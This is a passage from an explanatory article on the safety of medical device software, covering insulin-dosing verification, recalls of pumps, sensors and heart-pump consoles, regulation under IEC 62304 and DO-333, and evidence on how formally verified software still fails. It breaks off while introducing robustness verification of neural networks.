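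A contract requiring the calculation to count every recorded delivery exactly once would have ruled out this bug, and deductive verification suits such a contract well. For estimates with no single right answer, such as how fast a meal is being absorbed, the team mostly kept the old behaviour, including its known bugs. They planned to correct the bugs gradually while monitoring users' glucose.

When run side by side on data from eight users, the old and new programs gave different insulin-on-board results in 1,420 of 328,146 calculations. In 95 of these, the difference changed whether the user appeared to have too much or too little insulin. In 30 simulated patients, however, both programs kept glucose in range 84.9% of the time, likely because an algorithm that doses again every five minutes can use feedback to partly correct its own errors. Like the Therac-20's protective circuits, this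 feedback protects patients but also makes bugs harder to notice.

### Three recalls

Three recent recalls of products for people with diabetes show what can go wrong outside a dosing algorithm.

| Product | Fault | Reported harm | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 app for Android, 2023 | Ignored a decimal point typed as the first character of a changed dose, so .5 became 5 | Two injuries, no deaths | The number in the app is the number the user meant |
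| Tandem's t:connect app for iPhone, 2024 | Crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery | 224 injuries, no deaths | The pump has power to carry out its commands |
| Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, 2025 | Some sensors gave falsely low readings | 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide | The reading is close to the true glucose |

The Omnipod and Tandem counts come from the FDA's recall notices. Abbott gave its figures in November 2025, when it said the fault affected about three million US sensors from one production line. It described the deaths and injuries as potentially associated with the fault and reported no deaths in the United States.

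The harm from all three products could have happened even with a complete proof of the dosing algorithm. Tandem's algorithm runs on the pump, and the phone app mainly displays data and lets users request doses. Anyone verifying the algorithm would probably have left the app out, but its constant Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down. A proof that every dose is within safe limits still holds when the pump delivers nothing. To cover this failure, engineers would have to prove that the pump keeps delivering and that no app can use more than a fixed share of its battery.

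A monitor like the one in GlucOS would not have caught these faults either. When a pump loses power, glucose rises above the predicted value, but GlucOS ignores rises because meals also cause them. When the Omnipod app turned .5 into 5, the system recorded and delivered five units. The user's glucose would then drop about as far as predicted from the recorded doses, so the check would pass even as it fell dangerously low.

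The monitor fails differently with the Libre fault. If a sensor always reads 50 mg/dL too low, the error cancels out when the program subtracts one reading from another, so the change looks normal. An automated pump using this sensor would withhold insulin from someone whose glucose was already high. If the reading dropped suddenly, the monitor would report an unexplained fall and stop the insulin, which would also be wrong. A finger-prick test can expose either error because it doesn't rely on the sensor.

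## Approved devices: what regulators check and what the recall records show

The manufacturers of the recalled pacemakers, insulin pumps and glucose sensors all had permission to sell them. In the United States, the evidence required for that permission depends on the device's risk class, from Class I (lowest risk, such as bandages) to Class III (highest risk, such as pacemakers). Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order, so a Class I recall is the most serious.

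Most infusion pumps are Class II devices, which manufacturers can sell once the FDA clears them. The manufacturer files a 510(k) submission comparing the new pump with one already on sale. The FDA clears the new pump if it has the same use and is at least as safe and effective despite any technical differences. The FDA can therefore clear a pump even if neither its software nor the older pump's has been formally verified.

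A Class III device usually needs premarket approval, and the manufacturer must present its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from clinical trials. These trials usually involve too few patients to reveal rare software faults. Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. They found that most features of the devices and their approval studies had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

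### What the rules ask of software

FDA guidance from June 2023 describes two levels of documentation for software. The agency recommends the fuller level if a flaw could cause death or serious injury without safeguards in place. The manufacturer then submits its software requirements, detailed design, risk analysis, test results and a list of known, unfixed bugs. Reviewers do not normally receive the source code.

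Most manufacturers produce these documents by following IEC 62304. The edition in force dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. The standard classifies software by the worst harm a failure could cause. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* defines Class A as software that cannot injure anyone, Class B as software that can cause only non-serious injury, and Class C as software that can cause death or serious injury. A higher class requires more work. For example, only Class C software needs a detailed design for every unit of code.

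When choosing the safety class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. Under this rule, AECL could not have used its fault tree, which gave a 10<sup>-11</sup> chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy, to put the Therac-25 in a low class. A safeguard outside the software can lower the class. For example, a pump with a mechanical valve that limits the flow may need less evidence about its code, which is reasonable as long as the valve works.

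The manufacturer must also manage risk, usually under ISO 14971 (current edition 2019). Its engineers list hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, reduce the risks they judge unacceptable, and check their estimates against experience after the device goes on sale. New US quality rules, described in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopt ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device companies' quality systems. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS that the change makes risk management more explicit without adding requirements.

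In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including verification, validation and risk management. The EU has not harmonised IEC 62304 with this regulation, so following the standard does not automatically satisfy the law, but the Johner Institute regards the standard as the state of the art.

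None of these rules requires or forbids a proof. MathWorks' *IEC 62304* describes the standard as focused on "processes, not methods", and a manufacturer can set its own acceptance criteria for each unit of code. The planned second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), but the Johner Institute thinks it may not appear until 2029. The committee's brief for that edition gives "formal review methods" as an example of the highest rigour, but this means colleagues reading a design under set rules rather than a mathematical proof.

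### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aircraft manufacturers develop software under a standard called DO-178C. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published a supplement, DO-333, that sets out when a proof counts as evidence. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the manufacturer must state and justify every assumption.

A manufacturer that meets these conditions can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests, such as tests of individual routines against their detailed requirements. It must then provide other evidence for everything those tests would have shown. For example, testers usually measure which parts of the code have run, which can reveal code that serves no requirement, so a manufacturer that omits the tests must look for such code another way. If it proved properties of the source code, it must show that the compiler preserved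 them. It must still test the finished program on the real processor.

Medical regulators could accept mathematical proof as evidence alongside tests. Malhotra and colleagues point out that a national regulator did so for the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. They also report that proof entirely replaced unit testing on the Paris Métro's Line 14. But IEC 62304 doesn't specify which tests a proof can replace, so a device manufacturer that writes proofs will probably have to pay for the usual tests as well.

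### The BD Alaris pump

The Alaris System, from the American company Becton Dickinson (BD), is a set of hospital modules that pump drugs and fluids and monitor vital signs. BD sold it under 510(k) clearances. On 4 February 2020 BD announced a recall over five problems:

- software errors that produced a particular group of error codes
- faults in programming a delayed infusion
- a low-battery alarm that could fail
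- the priority between two alarms, one for the end of an infusion and one for the slow flow that keeps a vein open afterwards
- users' mistakes in programming a custom concentration

The FDA classified this as a Class I recall. Becker's Hospital Review's *Becton Dickinson recalls infusion pumps linked to 55 injuries, 1 death* puts the number of pump modules at 774,000. It does not divide the injuries among the five problems.

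A proof of the code could plausibly have prevented the software errors. It would have helped less with the alarms, because someone with clinical knowledge must first decide which alarm matters more. It also would not have stopped users from programming the wrong concentration, as happened with the painkiller pump.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety, but the manufacturer initially makes that judgement itself. BD had changed the Alaris software since its earlier clearances. Before it could resume normal sales, it needed a new clearance covering both those changes and the repairs, which it obtained in July 2023. *BD inks $85M settlement over Alaris defect disclosure claims* (Whooley, 2023) describes the long halt in shipping and the settlement that followed.

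Other Alaris faults were not in the software. In August 2020, BD recalled modules with stuck or unresponsive keys after 976 complaints but no reported injuries, according to the FDA. In late 2025, BD told hospitals to stop using any device they had dropped or severely jarred, MedTech Dive reported.

A March 2025 correction concerns software that sends a doctor's order straight to the pump. Such a link could have prevented the Edmonton overdose, but FDA's *Medical Device Recalls and Early Alerts* gives the reason for the correction as a risk that outdated requests could load. With the link, engineers no longer have to assume that the nurse types the right number, but they do have to assume that the order in the system is current. They can prove that a pump rejects any request older than a set age, but only if someone has thought to make that a requirement.

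### How many recalls are about software?

Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues carried out the first large automated study of computer failures in FDA records. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 paper from the same group, describes how they wrote language-processing tools to extract recalls and adverse event reports, then sorted the computer failures by type of fault, device, repair and number of devices recalled. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* reports that 1,210 of the 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011, or 23%, involved computers. Software accounted for 64% of those, which is about 770 recalls, or 15% of the total. The other main causes of the computer-related recalls were hardware, batteries and faulty inputs and outputs.

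*Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* reports a separate count of 1,845 recalls from January 2009 to May 2011. It also puts software at 15%, compared with 50% for mechanical problems.

Alemzadeh's study also found that 94% of the computer-related recalls carried a risk of death or serious injury. This number seems to combine Class I with the less serious Class II. *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) analysed 54,165 recall records of all kinds, and 95% were in these two classes. By this measure, computer failures were about as serious as other faults.

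*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent count, covering 43,100 recalls of non-AI 510(k) devices and using the cause the FDA recorded for each. Six of the FDA's causes concern software, and they account for 3,715 recalls, or 9%. But 9,639 recalls, or 22%, mention software somewhere in the record. The fall from 15% in the earlier study to 9% in this one is not evidence that software has improved, because the two studies sorted recalls differently.

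In Atalay and Yigit-Sert's recall data, which run from November 2002 to October 2025, the share attributed to software depends heavily on how they sorted the causes. Their "software" category holds only 0.7% of the records because they counted software design errors under "design", which holds 27%. For another 29%, the cause was unknown, under investigation or "other".

Recall counts do not measure harm. One record can cover 774,000 pump modules, and another only a few dozen consoles. Recalls also miss most user errors, because a manufacturer recalls a product when something is wrong with it. A pump that correctly delivers a mistyped rate, for example, may never appear in these figures. In Chen and colleagues' data, "use error" accounts for 273 recalls, or 0.6%.

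### Ivenix: repairs that needed repairs

The FDA's public notices for particular devices are more detailed than the databases, and the notices for two product lines are detailed enough to judge what a proof might have done. One is Ivenix, a hospital infusion pump that Fresenius Kabi sells and that reached the market through a 510(k). FDAnews' *Fresenius Kabi’s Ivenix Infusion System Gets Another Class I Recall* describes several dangerous faults in version 5.8.0 of the pump's software, which the company replaced with version 5.9.1.

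In January 2025 the company recalled version 5.9.2 and all earlier versions. According to the FDA's *Update on Alert*, the pump stopped working if someone paused an alarm's sound 70 times or more. If each pause lasted two minutes, that would take less than two and a half hours. A tester would be unlikely to try this, but a proof that the pump keeps working after any number of presses would have to cover that case.

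The other fault appeared if a nurse started a secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one finished. When the secondary infusion ended, the pump resumed the primary drug at its full rate and continued until someone stopped it or the bag ran out. Like the Therac-25's fault at Tyler, this one depends on timing, so it suits a model checker. The rule to check is that flow never exceeds a trickle once the programmed volume has been delivered. The rule can't require flow to stop completely, because many pumps keep a trickle going to hold the vein open.

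Version 5.10 repaired both faults, but in November 2025 the company warned of two more in version 5.10.1 and earlier. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* explains that typing a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, could freeze the pump's screen if the rate exceeded the hospital's limit for the drug and the nurse then pressed "Back" or "OK". Pumps that had run for long periods on battery power could also overestimate the charge left and shut down without the usual warnings.

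The repair, version 5.10.2, introduced a new battery fault. The company had told hospitals to replace batteries at 70% health or less. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* reports that the new version could show a false battery health value, typically 69%, and set off an alarm that shut the pump down unless someone plugged it in. The company advised hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in at all times.

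### Impella: a display that can stop a heart pump

Abiomed's Impella is a small pump on a catheter that moves blood for a failing heart, and a bedside console, the Automated Impella Controller, runs it. The console went through premarket approval, the stricter US route, so its recalls cannot be attributed simply to the 510(k) system.

FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction* describes a fault that affects patients whose own hearts are barely pumping. If the patient's blood pressure shows almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes and the pressure in the left ventricle then changes suddenly, the console can restart. The screen goes black, and the pump may take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level of support. Changing the console would solve the problem if a part had worn out, but it does not help here because the replacement runs the same faulty software.

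The fault comes from a calculation that estimates the ventricle's pressure. Hiding the estimate on the screen does not prevent the restart, because the calculation still runs. The FDA's notice describes the cause only as "an internal software error". If that means a run-time error such as a division by zero, sound static analysis would have flagged it. It would be more useful to verify that no failure in this calculation can stop the pump. Engineers could ensure this by separating the calculation from the pump's control program, so that a failure would affect only the estimate.

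The cause of another Impella fault is not public. FDA's *Blood Pump Controller Correction* reports that a console may fail to detect a newly connected pump and show no alarm. In a third fault, which involves first-generation Impella 5.5 pumps, some older software could delay the alarm for a blockage in the system that keeps the pump's motor clear. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Abiomed Automated Impella Controller (AIC)* (2026), which covers 62 consoles, gives the cause only as "Software design".

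Other recalls of the same products involve physical parts. Some Impella consoles contained capacitors rated for 25 volts instead of 35, according to the FDA's *Catheter Controller Recall* notice on driver circuits. The FDA's *Catheter Controller Recall* notice on purge retainers attributes a cracked part partly to the force users applied. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* concerns Ivenix tubing sets that were assembled incorrectly, so that fluid could flow backwards.

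### What a proof could have stopped

The table sorts these faults and lists the injuries and deaths that manufacturers had reported in connection with each one. These reports do not establish that the faults caused the harm.

| Device and notice | Fault | Reported harm | Type | Could a proof of the code have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivenix, 2025 | Seventy alarm pauses disable the pump | None | Code | Probably |
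| Ivenix, 2025 | Infusion starts as another ends, causing an overdose | None | Code | Probably |
| Ivenix, February 2026 | Leading zeros freeze the screen | Two serious injuries, counted together with the next fault | Code | Probably |
| Ivenix, February 2026 | Pump overestimates a worn battery | See above | Missing requirement | Probably not |
| Ivenix, July 2026 | False battery reading shuts the pump down | None | Code or missing requirement | Unclear |
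| Impella, June 2026 | Console restarts and the pump stops | Two serious injuries, one death | Code | Probably |
| Impella, December 2025 | Console does not detect the pump | Three deaths | Not stated | Unclear |
| Impella, March 2026 | Blockage alarm comes late | Not given | Code or missing requirement | Unclear |
| Impella, 2025 | Capacitors with the wrong rating | One death | Hardware | No |
| Impella, 2025 | Cracked retainers | Five serious injuries | Hardware and use | No |
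| Ivenix, January 2026 | Misassembled tubing | None | Hardware | No |

A proof of the code would probably have stopped four of the eleven faults, and perhaps as many as seven. Between one and four of the five reported deaths are linked to faults that a proof might have stopped. This range is proportionally wider because three of the deaths are linked to the unexplained detection fault.

These verdicts are rough. The notices describe what a device may do and how hospitals can work around it, but rarely describe the code. If the Ivenix designers never decided what should happen when two infusions coincide, the fault is a missing requirement, and a proof against their specification would have passed. A verdict of "probably" is also based on the assumption that somebody would have stated the right property. The FDA can revise a recorded cause until a recall ends, and some causes are ambiguous.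 It lists the reason for a 2025 ventilator recall as "Programming Errors", which could mean faulty code or a technician's wrong settings. The eleven faults are also not a random sample, since they come from two product lines that had many recalls and unusually detailed notices.

### A proposal to fit proofs into IEC 62304

In September 2026, Malhotra and colleagues proposed adding proofs to each stage of IEC 62304. Two of them co-founded the company Assurea, and others work at the device manufacturers Fresenius Medical Care and Baxter. Three, including the chief executive and chief technology officer, work for Runtime Verification, which would gain business from the plan.

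| Stage | What the proposal adds | What it could have done for Ivenix or Impella |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A list of properties to prove and the assumptions behind them | Made someone write down that the battery estimate stays accurate with wear |
| Units of code | Contracts, deductive verification and sound static analysis, alongside the usual tests | Exposed a run-time error in the pressure calculation |
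| Integration | Model checking of the design | Found the infusion that starts as another ends |
| Whole system | Checks against a model of the patient and the pump | Found the restart, if the model patient could go 80 minutes without a pulse |
| Release | An assurance case, with unproved properties in the risk file | Warned reviewers if nobody had proved anything about battery readings |
| Changes | New proofs wherever a change breaks an old one | Caught the false 69% reading, if an earlier proof covered it |

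The last stage may be the most valuable. Fresenius Kabi repaired the Ivenix software repeatedly, and version 5.10.2 introduced a fault while correcting others. Rerunning proofs after every change would make such faults less likely, as long as the properties cover the part that changes.

The paper's strongest claims go well beyond this. Malhotra and colleagues write that formal verification "checks against every possible failure mode" and can ensure that an artificial organ "cannot spontaneously reach a shutdown state". An Impella console with the wrong capacitors can stop the pump no matter how thoroughly engineers have verified its code. Malhotra and colleagues are more careful in a later section, where they concede that proofs leave gaps.

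They also argue that regulators will find proofs easier to trust than test results. That may be true of a contract on a single routine, which a reviewer can read in a few lines. It is less obvious for a whole device, where the reviewer must also judge the patient model, the assumptions and the argument that connects the model to the code. The paper gives no example of a medical device that was cleared faster because of a proof. It also does not apply the method to an actual device or estimate the cost of the extra work, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it whether proofs would cost less than another recall.

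## How often verified software still fails

Few medical devices with formally verified software are documented in clinical use. The neutron therapy machine in Seattle is the best described, and GlucOS controlled one person's insulin. Mashkoor (2015), in *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices*, modelled part of a dialysis machine in a formal notation and called the available experience "still sparse". There appears to be no documented case of a device with formally verified software harming a patient. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few patients have used such devices and recall notices omit how the manufacturer checked its code. Most evidence about how verified software fails comes from compilers, server software and railways.

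The labour that proofs require is one reason there is so little evidence on verified medical software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites the operating system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When the developers added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. Automatic provers need less labour, but Amazon has reported that code verified with Dafny, the tool the GlucOS team used, sometimes stops verifying after a small, seemingly unrelated edit.

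Proofs take much less work if engineers try to prove less about the software. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) covers 73 proofs that code in embedded operating systems makes no memory errors, and gives a median of 72 minutes to write a proof covering 185 lines. At that rate, proving the same for an infusion pump with 170,000 lines of code would take about 1,100 hours, but the proofs would not show whether the pump delivers the correct dose.

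### X-ray control software at Philips

Philips Healthcare has published the most detailed measurements of formal techniques in a medical product. Between January and August 2011, five developers rewrote two parts of the software for an X-ray system that doctors use to guide catheters during minimally invasive surgery. One part handles X-ray requests from pedals and hand switches, and the other exchanges patient and examination data with another subsystem.

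The team used a commercial method called Analytical Software Design (ASD). Developers fill in a table that must give a response to every event in every state, including events nobody expects in that state. A model checker then looks for deadlocks, forbidden calls between components, and behaviour that doesn't match a component's declared interface. If it finds none, the tool generates the code. To limit the number of states, the model checker examines one component at a time against the interfaces of its neighbours. Even so, one component with only two states of its own took almost two hours to check, because messages could queue up for it in any order.

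ASD suits control logic but not data processing, so the developers wrote the rest of both parts by hand. *Evaluating the effect of a lightweight formal technique in industry* (Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues, 2015) compares the coding defects that Philips found in the ASD code and the handwritten code during in-house testing.

| Part | Code | Lines | Defects | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
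| X-ray requests | Generated from checked models | 14,006 | 13 | 0.93 |
| X-ray requests | Handwritten | 5,784 | 10 | 1.73 |
| Data exchange | Generated from checked models | 25,238 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Data exchange | Handwritten | 9,489 | 18 | 1.90 |
| Both | Generated from checked models | 39,244 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Both | Handwritten | 15,273 | 28 | 1.83 |

The handwritten code had about five times as many defects per line as the checked components. These took 2,378 hours to develop, at 16.5 lines per hour. Both parts together, including all overheads, took 5,701 hours, or 9.6 lines per hour, compared with the roughly two that Philips normally expected. The developers had little background in formal methods and took a one-week course, but afterward they spent considerable time learning to design for the tool.

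The most serious weakness of the comparison is its reliance on line counts. Generated code tends to be longer than handwritten code that does the same job, which lowers its number of defects per line and raises its apparent productivity. Osaiweran and colleagues describe two other projects whose developers estimated that generated code was 2.3 and 2.6 times as long as it needed to be. If the same was true at Philips, the five-fold advantage shrinks to about two-fold, and the advantage in the X-ray request code disappears.

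The two kinds of code also did different work. Some of the handwritten code was glue code, which the developers of the generic infusion pump had found to be the most error-prone part of their project. Philips did not count the errors that appeared when developers first connected the generated code to older software, because the developers fixed them before counting began. The nearly perfect data exchange code had simpler behaviour, and several teams had reviewed its main interface. The counts end before release, so they do not show how the software performed in hospitals.

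None of the 14 defects in the checked code was a deadlock or a forbidden call, the faults that ASD rules out. In one, a user pressed and released several pedals and switches, and an X-ray stopped when it should have resumed. ASD checks a fixed list of properties, and developers cannot add one about which X-ray should resume. Seven of the defects were in a single complicated component. Four of these came from failing to update a variable before changing state, one from forgetting to store a value, and two from missing requirements.

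Wider surveys also find that formal methods improve quality, but their evidence is weaker. Mashkoor reports that 92% of the 62 industrial projects surveyed by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) saw better quality than with other techniques. These are the participants' own judgements, and people whose projects went badly may be less willing to describe them.

### Bugs in software that somebody had proved

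Compilers are useful for studying this question because their faults are easy to recognise. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

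One of those compilers was CompCert, whose main translation and optimisation steps have a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that first reads the source code. In about six years of processor time, they found none in its proved optimisation steps, although every other compiler had bugs in its own. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) describes the result on the blog of Richard Lipton, who had argued in 1979 that program verification was bound to fail.

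Verified server software has also had bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers must stay consistent with one another. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes their account that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. After more than eight months of searching, the team had found no bug in the verified protocols themselves.

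Specifications are the hardest of these places to check, because a prover has nothing to compare them with. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, raises the question of whether a specification requires the system to carry out each request at most once. If it doesn't, a program can be proved correct and still act twice on a message the network delivered twice, which in a pump could mean a second bolus.

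In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptography library, including an error in the specification itself. One formula should add half the divisor before dividing, so that the result rounds to the nearest whole number, but the specification always added 1,664. With a divisor of 16 and an input of 1, the formula gives 312 instead of 208. A program proved to match that formula would give the same wrong answer. Similarly, a dose calculation proved to match a specification with a wrong conversion factor would give the wrong dose.

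*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on a version of the zlib compression library verified in Lean, a proof assistant that can also run code. An AI agent ran the program on about 106 million test inputs and found no memory error in the verified code. The agent did crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and it found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 to n. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more. The counter in the Therac-25 wrapped round in the same way at 256.

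Proof checkers can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), it was accepted by Lean's kernel, the program that checks every step, and by Nanoda, a separate checker. Three days later a programmer traced the false result to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a very short bogus proof appear checked. An engineer honestly trying to verify a pump is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. But a regulator who receives a proof from a supplier needs more than a checker's approval, and a second checker may not add much if it accepts the same mistake.

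In all these cases the proved part performed well, and the failures came from specifications, tools and unproved code. The missing records in the neutron machine's program and GlucOS's nine bugs, mostly in code that handled settings, fit the same pattern. The failure rate of "verified software" therefore depends mainly on how much of the finished system the proof covers.

### The railway record

The standard success story is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose developers report no faults since it opened in 1998. Osaiweran and colleagues report that independent testers also found no defects in its 86,000 lines of verified software before the opening. Most of the developers were new to formal methods, but they had experts to help them and finished on schedule.

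Siemens used a formal method to rebuild FALKO, a railway planning package of about 11,900 lines, and only two defects appeared after release. Osaiweran and colleagues found no published defect count for a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which was built with the same method as Line 14. They searched back to the late 1980s and found only 13 projects with usable figures on quality or productivity, so the published record may favour projects that went well.

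Proof may not be the only reason for a good record. Sony's engineers wrote a formal specification for the software on a smart card chip, with 66,000 lines of test cases, and used it as a guide in writing 264,000 lines of C++. They found 440 errors before integration testing, and customers had reported none since release. Much of the benefit seems to have come from writing the specification precisely and testing it.

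A metro line is also an easier setting for verified software than a hospital. One operator controls the track, trains and signals, so it can make many of the proof's assumptions about the environment true. If something goes wrong, the train can usually stop, which is not an option for a pacemaker.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a device fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. At the same confidence level, Line 14's 28 years of service without a failure rule out only failures more frequent than about one every nine years.

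Aviation regulators want failures that could bring down an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing cannot establish a rate that low. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several independently written programs, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

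Testing can detect failures that occur at modest rates, and it deserves more credit for this than advocates of proof usually give it. Medtronic estimated that each of its recalled pacemakers had a 2.8% chance per month of a long pause. Testing a hundred devices on a bench for one month would have had about a 94% chance of revealing at least one. The formula assumes that trials resemble real use, so this holds only if the bench reproduced the rare combination of events that triggers the pause. The same caution applies to the 106 million inputs to the Lean program, because the testing tools chose inputs likely to cause failures.

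Once a device is on sale, patients' use of it provides operating hours for measuring its reliability. The 156,957 recalled pacemakers would together run for three billion hours in a little over two years. But patients would have been the test subjects, and the manufacturer would have to learn of every failure for the measurement to be accurate.

### The probability of perfection

A proof gives a reason to believe that a program never fails in a particular way, rather than an estimate of how often it fails. Some doubt remains about whether the proof, its tools and its specification are right. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) quantify this doubt using the probability of perfection, which is the chance that a program will never fail, however long it runs, given how its developers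 built and checked it.

The number is most useful for a pair of programs, such as an ordinary controller with a small proved monitor that can stop the pump. The patient is overdosed only if both fail in the same treatment. Multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, because a treatment that confuses one program may well confuse the other. But the monitor can fail only if it is imperfect, and whether it is imperfect does not change from one treatment to the next. Whether the controller fails in a randomly chosen treatment is therefore independent of whether the monitor is imperfect, which gives

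P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

The right-hand side is an upper limit because an imperfect monitor may still catch most of the controller's failures.

Suppose the controller has completed 30,000 realistic test treatments without an overdose, so its failure probability is at most about 1 in 10,000. The monitor stops the motor whenever flow times concentration exceeds the limit, and an engineer estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is faulty despite its proof. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at most about one overdose per million treatments. To show that by testing, the manufacturer would need three million treatments without an overdose instead of 30,000.

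That calculation assumes that the specification is right. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for misunderstandings that affect both programs, and the multiplication does not reduce it. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the shared specification has a gap, such as no check on the concentration the nurse types, and that such a gap would cause an overdose in 1 treatment in 1,000. On average, this adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 overdoses per million treatments.

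| Chance that the monitor is imperfect | Overdoses per million from program faults | From the specification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even a mediocre monitor removes most of the risk, and better proofs then add almost nothing. In the third row, a flawless proof would prevent one more overdose per million, while halving the chance of a gap in the specification would prevent five. The manufacturer would do better to send someone to watch nurses set up the pump, or to give the monitor its own way of identifying the drug. The average of 10 is also misleading for any one product, which has a 99% chance of no overdoses from a gap and a 1% chance of 1,000 per million.

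The inputs to the table are guesses, and the probability of perfection is the hardest to support. The 3/n rule applies to it too, so showing with 95% confidence that at most one monitor in 1,000 is imperfect would take about 3,000 fault-free monitors built the same way. Osaiweran and colleagues found 13 projects, several with known defects. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three systems they examined, once they included the code around the proofs. A 25-line monitor, like the dose limit in GlucOS, should do much better than a distributed database, but 1 in 1,000 would still be a judgement about one small program and everything it runs on.

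The formula also covers only failures to act. A monitor that stops the pump when nothing is wrong does harm even if the controller is flawless, so Littlewood and Rushby treat such false alarms separately. Wrongly stopping a painkiller pump may leave the patient in pain for an hour. Wrongly stopping an Impella heart pump could kill the patient, so the monitor's designers would have to prove both that it always intervenes in time and that it never intervenes needlessly.

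## Devices that learn, and proofs written by AI

All the proofs described so far compare a program with a written specification. Nobody can write such a specification for a program that finds tumours in X-ray images, because a radiologist can recognise a tumour but cannot give a formula for the patterns of pixels that show one. Developers collect images that doctors have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". They use these to train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), until its labels mostly match the doctors'. The labelled images take the place of the specification, but they cover only the patients in the collection.

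The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of the listed devices used generative AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%, or about 1,230 devices. AI-enabled devices reach the market by the same routes as infusion pumps and pacemakers, and none of those routes requires a proof.

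### Proving that a label is stable

Researchers can still prove other things about a network. The property they study most is local robustness. For a network f, an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x

In other words, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the label. Researchers often set ε to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The property matters because tiny, deliberately chosen changes can alter the label an ordinary network gives an image, even when a person would see no difference. Testing every variant is impossible. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are more than 10<sup>1,465</sup> variants.

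A verifier therefore works with ranges, much as sound static analysis does. Take a toy network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two patches of an image. It has two neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.4)

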